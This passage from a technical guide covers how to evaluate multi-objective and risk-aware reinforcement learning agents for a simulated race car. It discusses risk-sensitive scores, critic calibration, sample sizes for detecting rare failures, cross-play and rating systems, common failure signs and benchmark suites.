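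A third common measure, sparsity, is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies, and lower values are supposed to be better. Štafa and colleagues point out that a set of policies gets a perfect score if they are all in the same place.

### Scores that include risk

Hypervolume and expected utility usually use average returns, so they leave out risk. A policy that always returns (3, 1) has the same average return as one that returns (6, 2) or (0, 0) with equal probability, so metrics based on averages give both policies the same score.

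| Measure | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume of the averages | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of returning at least (2, 1) | 100% | 50% |
| Average minus half the standard deviation, first objective | 3 | 1.5 |
| CVaR at 20 per cent, first objective | 3 | 0 |

The chance of meeting a constraint distinguishes the two policies, but it doesn't measure how badly a policy fails when it misses. It also depends on where the limits are set. If the team needed at least 4 on the first objective, the gamble would succeed half the time and the steady policy never would.

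A return-and-variance score rewards a high average and penalises variation. Cai and colleagues evaluated DPMORL using 100 random sets of weights on the averages and standard deviations, alongside 100 random constraints. The standard deviation treats unusually good and bad runs alike. For example, on one objective, a policy that returns 6 or 0 at even odds gets the same score as one that returns 4 in nine runs out of ten and −6 in the tenth, because both have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. The score also doesn't measure whether the car achieves its objectives in the same race, because it uses a separate standard deviation for each one.

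For a team that cares about single races, the simplest solution is to apply the utility to every saved return vector before averaging (ESR).

Random variation can also inflate the scores. Štafa and colleagues estimate the average return at each of 100 preferences from five runs, which keeps testing quick. If a network took the gamble at every preference, all five runs would return (6, 2) at about three of the 100 preferences. The hypervolume calculation would then keep those lucky averages and discard the rest. To avoid this, the designer can select policies with one batch of races and score them with another.

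### Checking the predicted distribution

To check a critic, the designer records its predicted return distribution for one situation, runs the frozen policy from there many times, and compares the observed returns with the prediction. The observed returns must use the critic's discount factor, and each run must start with the same stock if the policy uses one.

Suppose that, in a given situation, the critic's 10th percentile for charge left at the finish is 3 per cent. About 20 of 200 races from that situation should then finish with less than 3 per cent, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. If 45 did, the critic would be underestimating the risk. The designer should repeat this test for other percentiles and situations, because a critic that underestimates the risk in traffic and overestimates it on an empty track can look accurate overall.

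A critic can pass these checks on each objective and still mispredict how the objectives combine, so the designer should also compare the predicted and observed frequencies of joint events, such as both gaining a place and finishing with at least 3 per cent of charge.

Haußmann and Kandemir reduce the comparison to one number. They shift the predicted and observed distributions to the same average, measure the Wasserstein distance between them and divide that distance by the standard deviation of the observed returns. Because of the shift, the result leaves out any error in the predicted average, which the designer should report separately.

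Good driving is not enough evidence of a good critic, because an agent can perform well even when its critic predicts the distribution poorly. In the SV-DRL experiments on Hopper, a simulated robot, an agent with the SV-DRL critic earned an average return of 2,187, and an agent with a particle critic earned 2,180. The error in the predicted distribution was 2.3 standard deviations for the SV-DRL critic and 21.3 for the particle critic.

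They also tested whether the predictions lead to the right decisions in a resource-gathering task where the agent can die in an attack. When the chance of an attack was 10 per cent, the SV-DRL particles never led to the wrong choice under a limit on risk, while the best of the other critics did in 14 per cent of cases. When the chance was 2 per cent, the error rates rose to 13 per cent for SV-DRL and 41 per cent for the best of the other critics.

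### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose the battery runs flat in one race out of 200, a probability of 0.005. The chance of seeing no flat battery in n independent races is

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The probability of seeing no failures in 200 races is 0.37, so more than a third of such tests would miss the problem. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 600 races.

Measuring the probability of failure takes far more races. If the risk is 0.005, 600 races would produce three failures on average, but anything from none to seven would be unsurprising, so the test could barely distinguish that risk from one of 0.01. Estimating the risk with a standard error of about 10 per cent of its value takes roughly 20,000 races.

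If the agent has no failures in n races, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. For 200 races, that limit is about 1.5 per cent.

These calculations assume that the races are independent. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, repeating the same start gives the same race every time. A critic with 128 particles cannot replace the extra races, because it cannot represent a probability of 0.005.

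### Racing against unfamiliar opponents

A car that wins against its training partners may only have learned their habits. To test for this, the designer should keep some rivals out of both training and policy selection, then race every candidate against every rival, a method called cross-play. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on team battles in Pokémon, uses 100 games per pairing, which is enough to measure a win rate to within about 10 percentage points.

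The results go into a table of pairings. In this example, each row gives an agent's win rate against the agent in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Agent B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| Agent C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The Elo system, which also rated the Formula 1 strategists, predicts the chance that A beats B from their ratings R:

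1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

All three agents have the same average, so they get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50 per cent for every pairing. A team that expects to race against C should choose B, but the ratings do not show this. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes that no single scale can represent such a cycle.

Elo ratings also depend on which agents take part. If a copy of C joins the pool, B's average rises to 57 per cent and A's falls to 43, although neither agent has changed. For this reason, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against comparing Elo ratings between papers unless their tournaments were identical.

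Some rating systems allow for cycles. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) compares Elo with mElo2, which gives each player a vector as well as a rating, and with Elo-RCC, which learns categories of players that counter each other. Nash averaging instead weights opponents by their role in an equilibrium. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) points out that Nash averaging suits two-player zero-sum games, but not games in general. With only a handful of opponents, the full table of results is easier to understand than these ratings.

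The race car meets two rivals at once, so each column of the table should represent a pair of rivals. Five rival policies give 15 pairs, including those with two copies of the same policy. Each cell should also give energy use and collisions, since GT Sophy's developers found that some competitive agents drove too aggressively for human races.

The designer can also train an opponent specifically to beat the car. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an "exploiter", which any single-agent algorithm can train while the car's policy stays frozen. If the exploiter wins, it reveals a weakness in that policy, but a loss is weaker evidence that the policy is sound, because the exploiter's training may have failed.

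### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores one objective | Its return on that objective is no better than that of an agent trained without it | Reward scale, and how the training code sets the weights |
| A penalty swamps the rest | The car breaks few limits but drives slowly or refuses to attack | Pace and places at several penalty weights |
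| The policy does not respond to its preference input | Different weights produce nearly the same returns, or returns move the wrong way | Return on each objective against its own weight |
| The car breaks its energy budget late in the run | Spending follows the plan for most of the race, then overshoots | Charge used by each lap, the discount factor, and the stock input |

A single line of code can make an agent ignore an objective. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* found such a line in hindsight relabelling, which usually replaces negative returns with 0 before turning them into weights. A race with returns of −271 for time, −12 for energy and 1 for places would then be relabelled with all the weight on places. Rescaling each objective using its lowest and highest values removed most of the apparent harm in tasks where an objective is a penalty.

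Dulac-Arnold and colleagues looked for the point where a penalty becomes too strong by varying its share of the reward and plotting task performance separately from how well the agents respected the constraints. The agents soon learned to respect the constraints, but too much emphasis on them quickly made the agents worse at the task.

The rank correlation that de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose is a useful check on the preference input, but the tester should also report the size of the change. If five increases in the energy weight each raise the charge left by 0.01 percentage points, from 5.00 to 5.05 per cent in total, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the team has almost no control over the charge.

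The paper on relabelling adds a measure called abandoned preference mass, the share of preferences for which the agent achieves less than 90 per cent of a baseline's utility. Relabelling harmed 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved one. Mixing a quarter of the achieved trade-off with three quarters of the requested one restored 16 of the 19, and the abandoned share fell from 69 to 6 per cent. The measure works only for positive utilities. If the baseline scores −100, the threshold is −90, so an agent that also scores −100 would count as having abandoned that preference. The race car's time and energy returns are negative, so the designer would have to shift them above zero before using the measure.

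Late budget failures are easy to miss in averages over the whole run. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that violations clustered at particular moments, for example while a cart swung its pole back and forth. Suppose the car has 12 points of charge for three laps and uses 3, 3.5 and 6.5. It looks economical after two laps but finishes a point over budget. A low discount factor could cause this, as could a policy that isn't given how much charge it has used as an input. The designer should also test races longer than those used in training.

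### Benchmark suites

MO-Gymnasium is a common starting point, with small games such as Deep Sea Treasure and simulated robots that trade speed against energy. The best trade-offs are known for many of the small games but not for the robot tasks, most of which have only two objectives. The robot simulations are also deterministic apart from small variations in starting position, so they are a weak test of how an agent handles risk. *GraphAllocBench* adds that custom scenarios and objectives are difficult to design within the fixed rules of such games.

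Other suites test different abilities:

- **Recorded data:** D4MORL covers six robot tasks for agents that learn only from recordings. *FairDICE* (2025) describes five of them as having two objectives and one as having three.
- **Changing conditions:** Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025), in *BEAVER*, vary the buildings and operating conditions in an energy-management task. Existing methods found reasonable trade-offs but did worse under some of the variations.
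- **Several agents:** *MOMAland* (2024) was the first public suite for several agents with several objectives. It has more than ten environments, and for some of them researchers have not yet settled what counts as a solution.
- **Faults and delays:** The suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues adds sensor faults, delays and noise to simulated robots. When the researchers combined mild versions of these problems, the average score of D4PG, an agent with a distributional critic, fell from 983 to 514 on a walking robot and from 934 to 103 on a humanoid.

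None of these suites appears to combine a race against several rivals with a limited battery and rare failures. A benchmark can show that the learning algorithm works, but the team still needs its own race simulator to test the car.
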